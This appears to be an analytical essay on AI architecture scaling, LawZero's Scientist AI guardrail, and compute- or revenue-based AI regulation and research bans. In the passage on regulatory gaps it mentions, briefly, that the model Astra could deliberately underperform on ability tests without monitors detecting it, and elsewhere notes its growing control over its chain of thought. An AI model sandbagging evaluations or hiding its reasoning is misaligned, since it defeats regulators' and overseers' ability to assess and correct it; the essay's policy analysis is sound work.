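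The weak point of the example is its assumption that errors are independent, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A single learned feature that understated one kind of danger could produce thousands of the errors together, and the chance of learning that feature might not be small. R is also very hard to measure where it matters, since randomly initialised networks almost never predict text well. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute R or C directly, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it on their own. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies what would have to be true for the system to be safe. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

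LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honest predictions serve both. The system could still cost more than an ordinary model to train to the same accuracy. The formal case for accuracy assumes ever more data and compute, and the paper presents no experiments with a trained system, so training could cost 2 times as much, 26 times as much or even more. Running the system could also be expensive, because it can improve an answer by averaging over several explanations and estimating the probability of each statement in them. Twenty explanations of five statements each would require about a hundred estimates for one answer.

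In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues claimed that Scientist AI becomes safer with more compute, because its objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to it. If so, a developer that can't afford enough compute gets a system that is both less capable and less safe.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for research staff and dedicated computing. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and its system, Scientist AI, will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' models. Critics worry that frontier models are advancing so fast that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

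Using Scientist AI first as a guardrail partly answers these objections. A company could keep its own model and pay only for the checks, and the guardrail wouldn't need to match that model at everything. But it would have to predict the consequences of a more capable system's actions. If Scientist AI turned out to have a lower scaling exponent than the company's model, this would become harder as both systems grew.

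### Does architecture matter when abilities are equal?

The sceptic in the 2020 debate doubted that architecture would affect safety among equally capable systems. The weight-sparse experiments are directly relevant because they compare models with the same loss.

Gao and colleagues found that the tokens that were hard for sparse models were mostly hard for ordinary ones too. The correlation was about as strong as between two ordinary models with different random starts. But the sparse models' circuits were 16 times smaller. Architecture therefore seems to have had little effect on what these models did, but a large effect on how easily people could find out why. Knowing why matters for safety because good behaviour in a test can have more than one cause. However, these were small models that completed Python code, so they provide almost no evidence about whether architecture affects a system's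 goals.

If Bengio is right, goals come mainly from the data and the objective. A transformer and an xLSTM would then both lack goals if trained as Scientist AIs, and either could acquire them through ordinary reinforcement learning. The person who posed the 2020 question moved toward this view during the debate, and wished the question had been about architectures together with their training setups.

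Scientist AI restricts the choice of architecture in one way, because its predictor must keep no memory between questions. A recurrent network could meet this requirement by clearing its hidden state after each answer. The requirement would be much harder to reconcile with the kind of system Byrnes thinks general AI needs, one that keeps learning from its own experience. Apart from this restriction, having many workable architectures would help Bengio's plan, because LawZero could use the cheapest one and any extra cost would come only from the new data and objective.

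## Does a wide class make AI harder to predict and regulate?

If many architectures share a scaling exponent, developers can forecast a new design's loss from small experiments, but its abilities and behaviour remain hard to forecast. A wide class of scalable architectures also weakens rules based on training compute, because a limit that suits one design may be far too high for a more efficient one.

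### Loss, abilities and behaviour

Suppose that a laboratory tests a new design with 1,000 units of compute and measures a reducible loss of 0.60. It wants to know the loss at a billion units. If the design shares an exponent of 0.10 with designs that others have already scaled up, the answer is

0.60 × (1,000,000)^(−0.10) ≈ 0.15

If the laboratory knows only that the exponent is between 0.08 and 0.12, the loss could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.20. At an exponent of 0.10, lowering the loss from the top of that range to the bottom would take about 250 times the compute. If architectures shared the same exponent, a new architecture's loss would therefore be almost as predictable as a transformer's.

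Shared scaling exponents would also simplify forecasts of efficiency, which often assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate depends on the baseline. The efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. The yearly gain over the LSTM appears because transformers have a better exponent and training compute keeps growing. Among designs with the same exponent, this gain would disappear, and efficiency would rise only when someone found a better coefficient.

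Abilities are harder to predict than loss, partly because they can change abruptly while loss changes smoothly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts, and with 99.9 per cent, it succeeds in 90 per cent. Two designs with almost the same loss could differ by a few percentage points on each step, which would make one of them look incapable. Mamba-2 and the transformer differed in this way in the phone-book tests. Researchers therefore have to measure each important ability in each design at several sizes, and a shared exponent for loss saves them little of that work.

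Which of the things it could do a model actually does depends heavily on training after pretraining. For example, GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its chain of thought emerged especially during reinforcement learning. Nobody could have predicted that from a curve of loss against pretraining compute, even for a well-studied architecture.

### Would other routes prevent a stall?

In 2022, defenders of the wide-class view argued that progress was unlikely to stall for long, because researchers could try another approach if one stopped working. They also thought the field was immature, since simple hunches still produced large improvements and few people had seriously tried to use data more efficiently.

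The argument needs the routes to fail independently. Suppose there are six, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something they all depend on fails and stops every one of them. Each route can still have a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, if its chance of failing for its own reasons is 37.5 per cent. The chance that all six fail is then

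0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^6 ≈ 0.20

or 20 per cent. Adding a hundred more routes would hardly reduce it.

Transformers, hybrids and xLSTM all learn from much the same text with the same objective, and if Byrnes is right that frozen weights are the obstacle, they will all face it. They also run on the same chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. The hardware lottery increases this dependence, because the surviving designs are those that suit these chips.

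Shared dependence doesn't mean that a shared failure is likely. The defenders doubted that a shortage of data would block progress by 2025, and they seem to have been right. By late 2025, MiniMax-M2 had trained on about 20 times as much text as Chinchilla. Their argument also holds for failures specific to one architecture. If attention on long texts came to require too much computing power, developers could move further towards hybrids, which they already know how to build at scale. The argument gives much less reason to expect progress to continue if the text, the chips or the objective turn out to be the limit.

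### Can researchers recognise a better design early?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms, because a design whose advantage grows with scale may look no better than the transformer in a small trial, or even worse.

The 2022 change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more text is a better example than the transformer. In their analysis, the old and new methods were about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's 2020 study tested. The new method pulled ahead only at larger scales, and its advantage was about 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by their fit, was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models, which would have been hard to miss.

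Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives reasons to think that limits on compute would do less to slow discovery. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
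|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

The original transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight chips. Eight NVIDIA H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, could repeat them all in about three and a half hours.

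Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 operations, and about half with eight H100s. The hardware cap is looser if researchers have time, since eight H100s at the same speed could perform about 10^23 operations in a year. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

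These figures count only published experiments and leave out failed attempts, work inside closed companies, and much of the later testing that showed an idea still worked at scale. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than those who had plenty. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and caps could then slow discovery more.

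The two results are compatible because Barnett mostly measured the compute needed to invent something, while Gundlach and colleagues are concerned with the compute needed to recognise its value. Scher (2026) combines these findings in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Clusters of eight H100s are effectively undetectable, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, which are easier to detect.

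Which effect dominates depends on the exponents. If new designs differ from the transformer only in their coefficients, small experiments rank them correctly, and a cap does little to stop people finding better ones. If exponents vary, small experiments can mislead, and a cap slows discovery more. Even then, people could find better designs under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues found the LSTM's lower exponent using small runs at many sizes, though they already knew which designs to compare.

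### Thresholds based on compute

Training compute is a convenient basis for rules because companies plan it in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, like several others, defends compute thresholds on the ground that they spare low-risk training runs from unnecessary regulation.

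The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The same threshold applies to every architecture, although the ability that a model gains from that much training differs between architectures.

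Suppose that a transformer needs 3 × 10^25 operations to reach some dangerous ability, and a new design needs a tenth as many.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with the ability | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| New design with the ability | 3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Weaker transformer | 3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |

The presumption doesn't cover the new design, although it is just as dangerous. Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^24, but that would also cover the weaker transformer, whose reducible loss would be about 47 per cent higher if Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6 is right. Separate thresholds for each architecture would avoid this, but regulators would need to know how companies' models work and how much compute each design saves. If the designs' exponents differ, the saving changes with scale, so one conversion factor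 per design wouldn't be enough.

MiniMax-M2 is an example of this difficulty. By the usual estimate, its pretraining took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. The total is this low because the model uses only 10 billion of its 230 billion weights for each token. A model that used all 230 billion on the same text would have taken 4 × 10^25 operations, but it would probably have been better, so the saving in computation at equal ability is much smaller than the difference between these figures. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of two for the saving from this design, called mixture of experts.

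A tenfold gain doesn't require a new architecture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the higher rate, a tenfold gain would take about seven months. But developers who stay below a threshold may gain less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of progress could yield only a 20-fold gain, since the biggest improvements help mainly at large scale.

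Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over any fixed compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If regulators don't update the threshold, it can therefore miss an efficient, dangerous model while covering many ordinary ones.

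EU law allows for some of this. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its training compute, and must amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements make that necessary. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company whose model is above the compute threshold can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is an exception. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present.

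The guidelines also set a lower criterion, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A world model that learned to control robots might produce none of these. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose if it proved able to do a wide range of tasks, but someone would first have to notice that it could. Tests of ability can also be unreliable, since Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

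Another gap is that no existing threshold imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A developer could run a looped model with more loops, and perhaps improve its reasoning, without adding to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model cheaply on a stronger model's outputs. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work.

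That is a strong objection to relying on compute alone. The objection is weaker against using compute as *Beyond Training* recommends, to screen for models that need a closer look. Nearly all the most capable models still need a lot of compute, so a threshold catches most of them with little effort. A threshold is least reliable for unfamiliar designs that need much less compute, and a wide class makes such designs more likely.

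### Thresholds based on revenue

A rule could instead apply to companies above a certain size. Illinois partly did this with SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

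But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company's revenue counts only if the company is a frontier developer, and that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a new design cut the compute for a leading model from 3 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25, a company that trained only such models would fall outside the law, even with revenue of $50 billion. New York's law also requires compute costs of more than $100 million, and a more efficient design would lower those too.

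A test based on revenue alone would avoid this problem, because a company's income doesn't depend on how many operations its models need. But it would cover a large company with a harmless model and miss a start-up, a charity or a government laboratory with a dangerous one. Using the preceding year's revenue would also add a delay, so a new company could train and release a powerful model before it had earned anything.

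A wide class makes the problem of small developers more serious. Established companies have the most invested in the transformer, so an unusual design may well come from a newcomer. Lawmakers could apply the duties to any company that exceeds either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. That would cover a large company with an efficient design, but not a small company with the same design.

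### Restricting research

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to restrict research that makes compute thresholds obsolete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and prohibit research towards superintelligence.

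Proposals for international limits on AI training differ widely in how much computation they would allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that thousandfold range represents about six years of progress. Barnett argues that whatever limit governments choose, they would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise, a dangerous model might eventually require only a single consumer graphics chip.

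*Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would restrict efficiency improvements in frontier AI, training methods for widely available hardware, and AI paradigms beyond machine learning. It would therefore cover both better transformers and the kinds of replacement some critics of language models hope for.

A ban would be hard to enforce because many past innovations needed only equipment that nobody can reliably detect. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, AI review of companies' code, and inspectors stationed in laboratories, as American regulators have been in nuclear power plants since 1978. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which makes monitoring more practical. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort devoted to such research to between 1 and 10 per cent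 of its earlier level.

If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain that now takes about two years would take 20 to 200 years. But progress might slow less than that, because a single hidden group could find a much better design. The wider the class of workable designs, the more such discoveries a ban has to prevent. AI systems that do research would further weaken a ban, since people can copy these systems easily and monitoring human researchers wouldn't reveal what the systems do.

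Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and many of the verification measures would intrude on researchers' privacy. According to a summary of Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, benign and dangerous AI activities are also hard to tell apart.

This last problem affects safer architectures. Weight-sparse transformers will be useful at large scale only if they become far more efficient. Governments could exempt that research from a ban, but a method for training sparse networks with less compute might also help a developer build a more powerful model under the same compute limit.
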